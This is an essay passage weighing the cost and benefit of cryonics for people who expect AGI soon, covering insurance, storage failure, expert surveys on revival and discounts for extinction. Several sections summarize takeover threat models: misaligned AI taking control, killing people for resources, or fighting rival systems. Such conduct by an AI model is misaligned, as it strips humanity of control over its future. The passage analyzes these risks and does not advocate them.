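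If LEV arrives in 2030, using 0.8% raises the benefit from $5,900 to about $26,000, while the cost rises only to about $4,500. But most of the added deaths are accidents and other sudden deaths, after which people tend to be preserved badly.

niplav's score of 55% for accidents looks generous. A reader who had worked on investigations of fatal car crashes replied that they often involved massive head injuries, or would have left the body untreated for hours. This reader guessed that only about 10% of the victims died later in hospital, where a cryonics team could have reached them in time. If preservation were ideal for a tenth of the added deaths and useless for the rest, the benefit would be about $9,000. That is still twice the cost on niplav's values.

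The 65% average for quality is also slightly too high for someone who expects LEV soon. It includes deaths from heart disease and other illnesses of old age, which a 30-year-old would avoid if LEV arrived in 2030. The relevant deaths are those of people in their early thirties, which average a little under 60% by niplav's scores.

### What members pay even if they never die

Annual dues are the largest cost that does not fall when the risk of death does. Alcor now charges by age, and a 30-year-old would pay $2,400 in dues over five years. The expected cost of preservation over the same period is $165 on the program's curve and $720 on the life table. At Tomorrow.bio, dues are also several times the cheapest insurance premium. Young people pay mostly for membership, so the provider with the cheapest membership may suit them better than the one with the cheapest procedure. Sparks, for instance,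 charges nothing to sign up.

The cost also depends on the type of insurance. Term policies are cheap for the young because few of them die during the term. A permanent policy lasts for life and usually has a level premium, so members pay more than their risk justifies when they are young and less when they are old. In *The cost of cryopreservation*, Hoffman assumed that a fairly cheap permanent policy costs 0.5% of its payout each year, or $450 for $90,000 of cover. At the life table's death rates, the expected payout on that cover for a 30-year-old is about $145 a year.

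If LEV arrives in five years, the owner of the permanent policy will have paid $2,250 in premiums, much of it to cover the high risk of dying in old age. That would eliminate the $1,900 gain. Owners of some permanent policies can cancel them and recover a cash value, but it may not make up the difference. The comparison with fire insurance fits term policies much better than permanent ones.

With term insurance, the risk is instead that LEV comes late and the policy runs out first, perhaps when the member is 55 or 60. A new policy would then cost far more or be unavailable because of illness. Someone who is fairly sure of LEV by 2045 might reasonably take that risk, but it is less reasonable for anyone convinced by More's record of failed predictions. Inflation also reduces the value of the payout over long periods. At 4% a year, $90,000 paid out in 25 years would buy only what about $34,000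 buys today, so a member would need to start with more cover or add to it later.

The argument that cures may arrive before cryonics is needed is strongest against prepayment. Someone who makes a nonrefundable $90,000 prepayment has paid for the whole procedure, however unlikely they are to need it, so niplav's flat charge is about right for them. Someone who keeps $90,000 in savings still has the money if LEV arrives first. The provider's refund policy on cancellation therefore matters to anyone thinking of prepaying.

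### Time, and the people who have none to spare

Signing up also takes time. niplav estimated tens of hours to learn about cryonics and tens more to make the arrangements, but left these hours out of the program. For someone who values an hour at $50, a total of 40 hours would cost $2,000, slightly more than the whole gain with LEV in 2030. With LEV in 2040, the time would cancel the gain only if an hour were worth about $540.

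Some people give this as their reason for not signing up. One person who expects a high risk of extinction said that cryonics didn't seem a bad idea, but with so much else to work on, it had never become important enough to justify the hours. This makes good sense for someone who would otherwise spend the hours on work that might reduce the danger from AI, but it is less convincing for someone who would spend them on leisure. The 40 hours are also needed only once, and someone could spread them over a year at less than an hour a week.

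Waiting to join is a compromise, but people who wait may lose interest, become uninsurable or die, whereas members who change their minds can usually cancel with an email. niplav found that only people who fully trusted themselves to sign up later should consider waiting, and the error in the treatment of extinction probably made even that advice too favourable to waiting. When Alcor dues are paid yearly, waiting a year saves that year's dues but gives up that year's protection, so it makes sense only if the dues are worth more than the protection.

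A young person could postpone most of the cost by buying ordinary term insurance now and joining a provider only after a serious diagnosis, using the policy to pay for preservation. This would save years of dues. It would leave them without arrangements if they died suddenly, but people who die suddenly are often preserved badly anyway. niplav also mentions that Alcor has a cheaper associate membership, which lets people complete most of the sign-up process now and upgrade quickly later.

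Critics have also argued that a young person would gain far more by spending the time and money that cryonics requires on their health. niplav's estimates support this. With a 90% chance of preservation, a 5% chance of revival and a quality score of 65%, a member who dies has about a 3% chance of coming back. Preventing 3% of deaths before LEV would therefore be worth about as much as offering cryonics to everyone who dies. Treating high blood pressure or driving less could easily reduce some people's risk of dying before LEV by that much. Many members reply that they have already taken the easy precautions. People can also do both, but someone with untreated high blood pressure should see a doctor before spending time on cryonics.

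### Retirement savings under short timelines

People with short timelines also disagree about where the money for cryonics should come from. One view is that they have little reason to save for retirement if AI will probably kill everyone or completely change the economy before they stop working. If they earn well above their needs and have nothing better to buy, they give up almost nothing by paying for cryonics, because the money would otherwise go into a pension they don't expect to use.

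Others reply that the same beliefs that make a pension less valuable also make cryonics less valuable, so people who aren't yet retired should move money out of both and into things they can enjoy now, such as a holiday or a sabbatical. One answer is that some people already spend about as much on themselves as they can enjoy. For them, spending more would take effort, such as finding and managing a good personal assistant, and add little enjoyment.

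Both sides treat savings and cryonics as more alike than they are. If AI kills everyone soon, both are wasted and the sabbatical was the better choice. If AGI is late, people will need their savings in old age and will probably need cryonics afterwards. Their value differs if AGI arrives early and goes well. A pension may then matter much less, although nobody knows what savings would be worth. But cryonics could still save people who died just before the cures arrived. Short timelines are therefore a better reason to save less for old age than to drop cryonics cover for the next decade.

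Cryonics costs too little for most young people to have to choose between it and other uses of the money. On the corrected figures, 15 years of membership and insurance cost a 30-year-old about $11,800, or less than $800 a year. A well-paid person can afford that without cutting into their pension, and the money saved by forgoing cryonics wouldn't fund much of a sabbatical.

The choice is much harder for an older person who can't get life insurance. Prepaying could take $80,000 or more out of the savings they would need if AGI came late. It would also leave them with less to spend on new treatments that might keep them alive until LEV.

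## Does an earlier AGI make revival more likely?

niplav's program kept the chance of revival at 5% however soon longevity escape velocity (LEV) arrived. There are two reasons to think that an early AGI should raise it. A preserved person would spend less time in storage, so less could go wrong, and a superintelligence could do the scanning, repair or emulation that revival needs. Neither reason has any bearing on how well the provider preserved the person in the first place.

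### A shorter wait

If a provider has a constant 1% chance each year of losing the people in its care, the chance that someone is still in storage after n years is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% after 10 years and 37% after 100. Other failure rates give very different results.

| Chance of failure per year | Still stored after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
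| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |

An early AGI helps most if cryonics providers are likely to fail. Cutting the wait from 100 years to 10 makes a patient's survival in storage about six times as likely at a 2% annual failure rate, about 2.5 times at 1%, and about 1.1 times at 0.1%.

Nobody knows the true rate, but 1% a year is close to some informed guesses. In *Nectome*, an account of a visit to the company in March 2026, Harms gave a 40% chance that Nectome will fail within 50 years if AI doesn't transform the world, which is about 1% a year. Harms is an AI safety researcher who wants Nectome to succeed and bought two of its discount cards, so the estimate is unlikely to be too pessimistic. But a provider can fail without losing the people it stores. When the storage company CryoSpan shut down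 in 2002, another cryonics organisation took them in.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work in the field about the same danger. On average, respondents gave a 33% chance that organisational failure during storage would be enough on its own to prevent revival. The question didn't specify how long storage would last, but a 33% total risk works out to about 1% a year over 40 years, or 0.4% a year over a century.

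The risk is probably not constant either. A start-up is usually at greatest risk in its first few years, and someone preserved today has to stay preserved through those years even if AGI comes in 2035.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* raised a different objection, that short timelines mean faster social change and therefore less stability. Upheaval could bankrupt a provider or cut off its liquid nitrogen, and without new deliveries, people stored at −196°C begin to thaw within about a month. Some of the practitioners also worried that governments might seize providers' assets or that regulators might shut providers down.

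The same participant suggested separating the risk that grows with time from the risk that comes with new technology. If revival depends on AGI, preserved people have to get through the upheaval whenever it happens, and an early date only removes the years of waiting beforehand. This is a good answer unless a faster transition is also much more destructive. Suppose that a slow transition never disrupts storage and that the background risk is 1% a year. A fast transition after 10 years would have to carry about a 60% chance of destroying the stored bodies to be worse than waiting 100 years. If the alternative were waiting 30 years, an 18% chance would be enough. So the case for early AGI is strong if the alternative is a century in storage, but much weaker if it is a few decades. These figures leave out the possibility that AI kills everyone.

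### What the AI would have to do

McKenzie and colleagues divide the proposed methods of revival into three classes, and none of them exists yet.

Conventional cell repair would fix the brain in place. In a detailed proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, machines would clear out the blood vessels and line them with a mechanical system for moving material. Sensors inside the vessels would then scan the surrounding tissue down to features about 100 nanometres across, a computer would work out a repair plan, and tiny robots would replace the damaged molecules. The method would fail if a person's memories depend on details too small for the scan to detect.

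Molecular nanotechnology would take the brain apart layer by layer, record where its atoms or molecules were, and rebuild it from the original material or new material. The scans would be about a thousand times more detailed. Machines this precise could probably also undo the chemical bonds that aldehyde fixation creates.

In 2010, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth proposed embedding a fixed brain, slicing it and scanning the slices with electron microscopes to enable whole brain emulation. Critics pointed out that these images contain no molecular information, but other kinds of microscopy can already locate particular molecules in tissue.

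All three methods require a great deal of engineering, and then analyzing an enormous amount of data about each brain. A superintelligence should be good at both. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for the field, predicts that reversing the damage from current cryopreservation methods will be a major challenge, so the ability of whoever works on it matters a lot.

AI could make revival possible considerably sooner. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists when somebody would first emulate the brain of a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers were 2045, 2065 and 2125. For a human, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and 90% by 2200. If AGI arrived in 2030 and sped up brain emulation as much as Amodei predicted for biology in general, the first human emulation would come around 2040 instead of 2125. This estimate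 may count some of the speed-up twice, since the neuroscientists could have allowed for AI in their answers. The first emulation would probably use a brain in much better condition than most of those now in storage.

Revival could still come long after longevity escape velocity (LEV). Some advocates of brain preservation expect revival to come first, because they think uploading a well-preserved brain would be easier than reversing aging in a living body. Uploading would at least avoid the long wait to find out whether a treatment extends life. But aging research has living patients who want results and a large industry that can sell to them, while the practitioners who commented on funding for preservation research all called it insufficient. An AI company with limited laboratory space would probably use it for treatments for the living first.

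A delay is less serious for a preserved person, who only has to stay in storage for longer, than for a living one, who may die before LEV. But longer storage does lower the chance of revival. If storage has a 1% chance of failing each year and AGI comes in 10 years, a preserved person has a 90% chance of surviving storage if revival is possible immediately, but only 55% if it takes another 50 years.

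### Three surveys of experts

Three recent surveys asked whether revival could work at all. Emil Kendziorra, who runs Tomorrow.bio, and Andrew McKenzie, who works for Sparks, helped write all three. Both have a stake in the answer, although the surveys report plenty of scepticism.

The survey of neuroscientists ran from August to October 2024 and had 312 respondents. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were only 12% for the first group and 7% for the second. The invitation said the survey was about memory but didn't mention preservation.

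The researchers asked respondents to imagine a brain successfully preserved with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which combines chemical fixation with deep cold. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that it would retain enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories" was 41%. Few gave an answer close to that, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, but the difference could be due to chance.

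Decoding one memory is much easier than recovering a person, so the researchers also asked about emulation. Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that a structural map of an animal's brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species would be enough to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. If the recordings came from the same animal before preservation, the median rose to 62%.

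In October 2025, the same three researchers surveyed 334 American physicians through Sermo, an online network for doctors (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). They described an elderly patient with a healthy mind who is preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies then show that the brain is intact down to its synapses, the connections between neurons, and that the key molecules are still in place. The physicians estimated the chance that enough of the information behind the patient's memory and personality survived for revival to be technologically possible, "even in the distant future".

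The median answer was 25.5%, with medians of roughly 20% to 30% across specialties. On a separate question without those favourable details, 28% called it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% called it implausible. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates. They may have learned something that persuaded them, or people who already like the idea may read more about it. Few physicians study how the brain stores memories, so the neuroscientists' answers deserve more weight on that subject.

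The practitioner survey was much smaller. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people, whom they found through their own networks and among the speakers at a conference on the subject. They got 22 responses between April and June 2025, mostly from researchers and people who carry out preservations. Respondents had to assume that technology had advanced as far as it needed to and that the preserved people were still in storage. They then estimated the chance that each method would ever be technically able to revive "any people" preserved in 2025 or earlier. The averages were 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for molecular nanotechnology and 23% for conventional cell repair.

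These figures sound far more hopeful than the physicians' 25.5%, but the question was easier. A method that could revive only the best-preserved person in the world would still count. Five of the 22 also at least leaned towards thinking that an emulation would not be the same person, so not everyone would accept the result as revival.

Respondents weren't told to assume AGI or superintelligence in any of the surveys. The physicians could imagine any technology of the distant future, and the practitioners had to imagine very advanced technology, but the questions didn't specify who or what would invent it. In the practitioner survey, AI came up only in the discussion and in respondents' comments. One respondent expected AI crises to come before revival, and expected that a world dominated by AI wouldn't revive anybody.

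The feasibility questions set no deadline, so the date of AGI should make little difference to the answers. A neuroscientist who gives 10% because memories may depend on activity that stops at death has no reason to go higher if AGI comes in 2030. An early AGI can, however, change the chance that someone develops the technology and does so in time.

The practitioners also estimated the probability of separate causes of failure for a particular person who had signed up and would die within the next month. The causes that concern preservation include even an ideal procedure not being good enough (38%), the person dying too far from the provider (36%), the team carrying out the procedure too badly (35%), and nobody discovering the death soon enough (34%). An early AGI can't help with these, because the person dies before it arrives. It could reduce the risk of organisational failure (33%), of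 nobody ever developing a method of revival that is possible in theory (26%), and of technological civilisation collapsing (22%).

If those three risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.67 × 0.74 × 0.78, or about 39%. Removing them completely would then make success about 2.6 times as likely, raising niplav's 5% to 13%. McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying their estimates because the risks are related, so this is only a rough guide. An early AGI also wouldn't remove the risks completely. A doubling to 10% seems a reasonable guess for someone who expects AGI to arrive soon and go well. For the 30-year-old in niplav's model who expects LEV in 2030, that would raise the benefit of signing up from $5,900 to $11,800, while the cost stayed at $4,000.

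### What AI could not recover

No AI can recover information that no longer exists. McKenzie and colleagues compare a badly decayed brain to Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can decipher because too little of it survives.

To estimate when that point comes, they asked how long after cardiac arrest it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of synapses back to their cells, "even with advanced future imaging and inference technologies", if cooling began within minutes. Most respondents' estimates of when the chance of this would reach 50% fell between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops, and many chose 12 to 24 hours. Most were almost certain that it would happen within ten days. Harms is 90% confident that most cryonics patients wait more than a day between legal death and cryopreservation. If Harms and the respondents are right, many of the people now in storage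 have lost a lot of the information a superintelligence would need to revive them.

The blood vessels fail even sooner. Without oxygen, the cells lining the brain's smallest vessels swell and trap blood cells, and after about 15 minutes at normal body temperature, most of the brain has more or less permanently lost its blood supply. Harms estimated only a 15% chance that enough cryoprotectant reaches the most important regions of the typical patient's brain.

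Defenders of traditional cryonics reply that ice and dehydration push the brain's wiring out of place without erasing the information in it, so an AI that understood how this damage happens might work out where everything had been. CharlieT, who works for Nectome, agreed that destroying information is impossible in theory, even by cremation, but argued that recovering it from many traditional cases would be "incredibly difficult, even for superhuman AI". Nectome sells a rival method, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Still, CharlieT is right that the theoretical point doesn't help much, because the information in a cremated brain is spread through smoke and heat, and nobody will be able to recover it.

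Partial damage may be survivable. In one experiment, scientists cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to much the same visual patterns as before. Nobody knows whether memories are that robust, but if they are, a brain could lose many connections and keep most of the person. One practitioner said that death is not all or nothing, and counted a preservation as a failure only if it destroyed at least half of the mind.

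A superintelligence could also fill gaps by guessing. One reader of Harms's essay suggested checking a reconstructed brain against recordings of the person and anything they did in public. This could rule out bad reconstructions, but it can't restore a memory that left no trace in the brain or the records. The neuroscientists gave a higher estimate for animals with recordings from before preservation, which suggests that some useful information may not be in the structure, and no AI can make those recordings after someone has died.

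Some advocates argue that it is odd to expect AI to master biology yet think a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. This is a fair point about repair. Someone who expects AI to reverse aging already expects it to find and fix molecular damage in trillions of cells, so they can't consistently dismiss cryonics on the grounds that nobody will ever be able to repair a cracked blood vessel or remove a toxic chemical.

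Damage to memory is harder to repair than other damage, because repair usually relies on knowing what healthy tissue looks like. A machine can rebuild a torn cell membrane by copying an intact one, since people's membranes are much alike, but no other brain contains a copy of a particular person's memories. For the same reason, a future cure for Alzheimer's disease might stop the damage and regrow the lost tissue without bringing back what the patient had forgotten. A treatment for aging doesn't face this problem, because a living patient's memories still work.

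The argument also assumes that the brain is well preserved. In 2018, the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that researchers could trace its connections throughout. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote their report, nobody had shown the same for an entire human brain. Nectome can now preserve a pig in about five minutes, but as of spring 2026 it had not treated a human client. Its pigs were young and healthy, while its clients will be terminally ill and will take drugs that may not stop the heart for an hour or more. Harms estimated a 45% chance that full perfusion would be impossible in at least a quarter of cases.

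Someone who expects a great deal from AI can still doubt that cryonics will work for a person who died alone at home, but would find it harder to be sure that cryonics would fail for a person preserved within minutes of death.

### Somebody has to want to do it

An AI that could revive people might never use that ability. Alcor's *50th anniversary business model* makes restoring its patients to health and reintegrating them into society part of its mission, so at least one organisation would be trying. But Alcor may not have access to the technology or be able to pay for it. One practitioner gave a 15% chance that revival would stay too expensive for so long that everyone forgot about the patients.

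*Questioning assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects revival to be very expensive at first and to get cheaper quickly as machines take over the work. It compares revival with reading a person's whole genome, which would have seemed almost inconceivable a century ago and now costs about $200. If AGI makes most labour nearly free, cost should stop being the main obstacle. Whoever controls the AI would still have to allow revival, and they might revive people for reasons those people would hate. A law against emulating people could also prevent the most promising method, even in a rich and peaceful world.

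### If AI development stops for decades

A long pause in AI development would reverse both advantages, because storage would have to last longer and human researchers would have to develop revival with weaker tools. If the first human emulation came in 2125, as the median neuroscientist expected, someone preserved in 2026 would wait 99 years. At a 1% annual failure rate, they would have a 37% chance of still being in storage. Harms therefore thinks the need for companies like Nectome would grow if humanity agreed to hold off on superintelligence for a few decades.

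A critic of Nectome argued that many of the futures in which AI goes well involve a long pause without huge amounts of computing power, and that Nectome's clients probably can't be revived by scanning without that much computing power. As the critic understood it, Nectome was charging enough for 100 years of storage, after which it would have to throw people out or use new clients' money to look after the old ones.

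CharlieT replied that Nectome's price covers a revival budget and an endowment meant to store people indefinitely. Setting aside 100 times the yearly cost is just an easy way to size the endowment.

The reply's arithmetic is correct. If the fund starts at 100 times the yearly storage cost, the first year uses 1% of it. If the investments grow at least 1% a year faster than storage costs, the money never runs out. If they only keep pace with costs, it lasts 100 years, as the critic feared. If they fall behind by 1% a year, it lasts about 70 years. Over long periods, a diversified portfolio has usually beaten inflation by more than 1% a year, so the plan is reasonable in theory.

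Scale is a bigger problem. Harms estimated that Nectome would put about $30,000 per client into the endowment, which would provide $300 a year at a 1% withdrawal rate. Ten clients would provide $3,000 a year, roughly what Harms expects the electricity for one industrial freezer to cost, leaving nothing for a building, staff or lawyers. A thousand clients would provide $300,000 a year, which might well be enough. Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, expected thousands of preservations a year within a few years, but Harms was 94% confident that this was too optimistic.

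In spring 2026 the endowment didn't exist yet because Nectome had no preserved clients. The separate nonprofit that is supposed to look after them didn't exist yet either. Harms estimated that the company had about $750,000 at the start of the year and was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year. Without new income, that would last seven to nine months, so the first five years are a more serious concern for Nectome's clients than year 101.

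Nectome's clients might stay preserved even if the company failed. Nectome plans to keep them at around −30°C, which ordinary industrial freezers can maintain, and says that fixed bodies can spend weeks at room temperature without serious harm. If the endowment survived, another firm could be paid from it to take over their storage. If the endowment were gone too, Nectome says it would move people to Arctic permafrost, or cremate those who had asked for that instead.

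Alcor takes a more conservative approach. It has kept people in storage for decades, and its trust agreement restricts the Patient Care Trust to looking after the people it has preserved. In 2022, Alcor put $115,000 into the trust for each whole-body patient, almost four times what Harms expects Nectome to set aside. At a 2% withdrawal rate, that provides $2,300 a year. Harms estimates that liquid nitrogen costs about $180 a year per patient, so most of the money can go towards staff, equipment and the building.

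Even so, by 2010 Alcor was withdrawing 5% of the trust each year, a rate that its own paper *Cryopreservation funding and inflation* called unsustainable. The trust was smaller than it should have been because Alcor had accepted some members who had arranged too little money for their preservation. If investments had earned 3% a year above inflation and costs had stayed level, the trust would have run out in about 30 years. An unexpected bequest doubled its value in late 2010, and the withdrawal rate fell to 2.5%. Alcor warned that this kind of shortfall can go unnoticed for years.

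Alcor's finances have since improved. Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* reproduces a newsletter in which Alcor described 2025 as one of its stronger years for fundraising, with a major gift from the Rothblatt family. It now wants to build a second endowment to cover its operating costs. That would help in a long pause, because a trust for patients is much safer when the organisation around it isn't short of money.

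For someone who expects a long pause, Alcor is the financially safer choice, but its stored patients depend on regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen. Fixed brains are much easier to keep. *Questioning assumptions* estimates that long-term storage in liquid might cost $300 per person in total, and cites a brain bank in Geneva that holds more than 10,000 brains, many of them decades old. When McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a well-fixed brain would still be traceable after 50 years in a refrigerator, 16 of the 22 practitioners thought it likely or very likely, though they weren't asked about 100 years.

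## If AI may kill everyone, is preservation worthless?

Early AGI can make revival more likely only if it leaves somebody able and willing to revive people. Many people who expect AGI soon also think it may kill everyone, and some of them conclude that cryonics is a waste of money.

1. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to revive the people in storage.
2. AI will probably kill everyone.
3. Cryonics will therefore probably fail, so it isn't worth paying for.

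In 2025 someone asked on LessWrong how cryonics could make sense when the risk of extinction was so high. They argued that most catastrophes would destroy the tanks and the people in them, and that if anything did revive those people, it was increasingly likely to be a misaligned AI that would use humans for its own purposes. One commenter agreed that a higher risk of extinction makes cryonics less worthwhile.

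In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, Martin Randall suspected that many supporters had never made this adjustment. A cached thought is a conclusion that someone keeps repeating without checking whether the reasons for it still hold. In 2010 Yudkowsky had written that anyone who could afford children could afford to sign them up for cryonics, and was a lousy parent if they didn't. Randall thought Yudkowsky had grown quieter about cryonics as his estimate of extinction risk rose. Randall had expected some other supporters to change their minds publicly, but hadn't seen that happen. One person replied that any change would be hard to notice because only a few thousand people had ever signed up. Yudkowsky's relative silence is only weak evidence that he changed his mind, since someone who thinks the world is in danger has more urgent things to write about. By Randall's account, Yudkowsky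 still considers cryonics better than rushing to build superintelligence.

Extinction would almost certainly end cryonics as its members understand it. Even if some chemically fixed brains outlasted everyone, only the AI would be left to do anything with them. But the argument that this risk makes preservation worthless is weak because it assumes that something likely to fail isn't worth buying. niplav gave revival only a 5% chance before considering AI and still found cryonics worth the money for many people.

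### Discounting for extinction

If x is the probability that AI kills everyone before a particular preserved person can be revived, the expected benefit of cryonics to that person is multiplied by (1 − x). A 50% risk halves the benefit, a 95% risk leaves a twentieth of it, and only a 100% risk reduces it to zero.

The table below applies this discount to the corrected figures for niplav's 30-year-old. Those figures already account for extinction during the member's second life, but not during storage.

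| Extinction risk | Share of benefit left | Benefit if LEV comes in 2040 (cost $11,800) | Benefit if LEV comes in 2050 (cost $20,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $33,400 | $113,000 |
| 10% | 90% | $30,100 | $101,700 |
| 25% | 75% | $25,100 | $84,800 |
| 50% | 50% | $16,700 | $56,500 |
| 75% | 25% | $8,400 | $28,300 |
| 95% | 5% | $1,700 | $5,700 |

Signing up stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 65% if LEV comes in 2040, and about 82% if it comes in 2050. On Hanson's much lower valuation, signing up isn't worthwhile for this person at any level of risk.

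Someone who estimated a 5% chance of revival partly by asking whether civilisation would last has already included some of the extinction risk. They should discount the estimate only for the rest, or they will count the same danger twice. The discount can also cancel out a gain from AI. If an AGI that goes well would double the chance of revival from 5% to 10%, a 50% risk of extinction brings it back to 5%.

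niplav tried a version of this test in the discussion of Randall's question, by raising the extinction risk to 40% before 2035. As one would expect, this didn't make signing up worthwhile with LEV in 2030.

### How high is the risk?

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone run from below 1% to nearly 100%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they deserve less weight now. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, though he thinks people could still decide not to build it.

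Paul Christiano gave one of the most prominent recent warnings in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He thought a takeover in that time was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and that a slowdown would lower the risk but leave it exceptionally high. A week later he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen.

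These are Christiano's estimates of AI takeover, though headlines can make them look like estimates of extinction. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have no more success than one person fighting the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but that a takeover would be terrible even if nobody died, because people would no longer control their own future.

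People also disagree about how often takeover would lead to extinction. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no interest in people would destroy them. He wrote that the AI could use the energy in living things, and that the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect power. He added that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, so the AI would have a reason to get rid of them early.

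Christiano replied with a guess that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain. He was more worried about AI systems fighting each other, when a few days' delay might decide the winner, and about weaker systems that could take over only by killing or threatening people. He put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover nearer to 50% than to 99%. Soares answered that the post was only about a completely indifferent AI, and that he had other reasons to expect AI not to care about people.

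Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, reached similar numbers by adding up the ways people could die. If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance of extinction and expected around half of all living people to die on average. The extinction estimate combines a 15% chance that the AI's industrial expansion would kill everyone, for example by boiling the oceans, with about 4% from a deliberate wish to kill people and about 5% from the fighting during the takeover. Greenblatt described these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

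If Christiano's 50% and Greenblatt's 25% are both right, there is about a 12% chance that a takeover happens in the next three years and leads to extinction. The 30-year-old in the table would then lose only an eighth of the benefit.

But 12% is probably too low a discount for someone in cryonic storage, because people could survive a takeover that cryonics providers don't. Greenblatt suggests that an AI that cared slightly about humans might wreck the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. It could do that without maintaining liquid nitrogen deliveries to a cryonics facility in Arizona. Even a takeover that killed a tenth of humanity might interrupt deliveries for a month or so, which is long enough for people stored at −196°C to start thawing.

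Some arguments that humanity would survive also apply only to people who are awake. Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that a misaligned superintelligence would often choose not to destroy humanity. If several such AIs compete, people can flee from one that takes too much. A single AI with no competitors would benefit from keeping people productive, much as a dictator benefits from taxing a prosperous country. An AI with no long-term interest in people might still trade with them, because they could refuse to produce anything more. Someone in storage can't flee, has no output to tax and can't threaten to stop working.

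The safer choice is therefore to use the whole probability of takeover as x, except for takeovers that seem likely to leave the tanks intact. With Christiano's 50% risk, that halves the value of cryonics. niplav's 30-year-old would still gain about $4,900 more than cryonics costs if LEV comes in 2040. If the years after 2029 carry another, independent 50% risk, the total risk is 75%, and the same person would lose about $3,400.

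### Planning for the worlds where plans matter

Some people accept the discount but think it shouldn't affect the decision. One person who replied to the 2025 question compared cryonics with going to college. Both are useless if everyone dies, but skipping them wouldn't make extinction less bad. On this view, people should plan for the futures in which their plans can make a difference.

Whether this works depends on what else the money could do. Let B be the value of cryonics if humanity survives, S the value of the best alternative if humanity survives, and D the value of that alternative if everyone dies. Signing up is better when

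(1 − x) × B > (1 − x) × S + x × D.

If the alternative is also worthless when everyone dies, D is zero and the (1 − x) cancels. The choice then depends on whether B is greater than S, and the extinction risk makes no difference unless it is 100%.

For example, the 30-year-old who expects LEV in 2040 could put the $11,800 into a pension. If the pension is worth $11,800 in a future where people survive and nothing otherwise, the reply works. Cryonics is better even at a 99% risk, because it is worth $33,400 in that same future. If the person would instead spend the money on holidays and enjoy them before any catastrophe, the holidays are worth $11,800 in either case. The reply then fails, and cryonics is better only if the risk is below 65%.

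The holiday is a fair comparison for many people. In another comment, Randall wrote that extinction would not undo good lives already lived. A child whose life was saved in 2016 has had ten more years, whatever happens with AI. By contrast, nearly all the value of cryonics comes after AGI, so it is unusually exposed to extinction.

However, people who pay for cryonics as they go don't lose the whole $11,800 if the world ends early. At less than $800 a year, someone who signs up now and dies with everyone else in three years has spent under $2,400. The thresholds above are therefore somewhat too pessimistic for people who spread out their payments. They aren't too pessimistic for people who prepay, such as a 75-year-old who pays $80,000 upfront and thinks there's a 50% chance of a takeover within three years.

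Harms, who works at MIRI, has made the fullest case for preservation despite the risk of extinction, and Nectome paid for the work. After Harms wrote the earlier account of Nectome, the company offered to pay for more writing about its project and about cryonics in general. The first paid essay is about AI.

Harms concedes that Nectome doesn't matter very much if extinction is certain, because the preserved will share everyone else's fate. If there is some chance of survival, Harms thinks people should put great effort into increasing it. Cutting the risk from 95% to 92%, Harms points out, saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 3% to zero. Harms thinks anyone who could significantly reduce the risk for the price of a preservation should do that instead, but that most people can't seriously improve humanity's prospects at any price. They should compare cryonics with ordinary purchases,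 such as a bigger house or foreign travel, in Harms's view.

This is right for someone who cares only about their own survival. With LEV in 2040, niplav's 30-year-old has about a 1% chance of dying first and, if they do, about a 3% chance of being revived, so cryonics improves their chance of survival by roughly 0.03 percentage points. An $11,800 donation would have to cut extinction risk by the same amount to help them as much. At that rate, $39 million would take the risk from 100% to zero, and funders have already spent much more than that on AI safety.

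Someone who cares equally about everyone would also count the benefit of a lower extinction risk to about eight billion other people. A donation could therefore raise each person's chance of survival by billions of times less than cryonics would raise one person's, and still do as much good. Harms argues that most people can't noticeably change the odds, but a change too small to notice could still be worth more than the $11,800.

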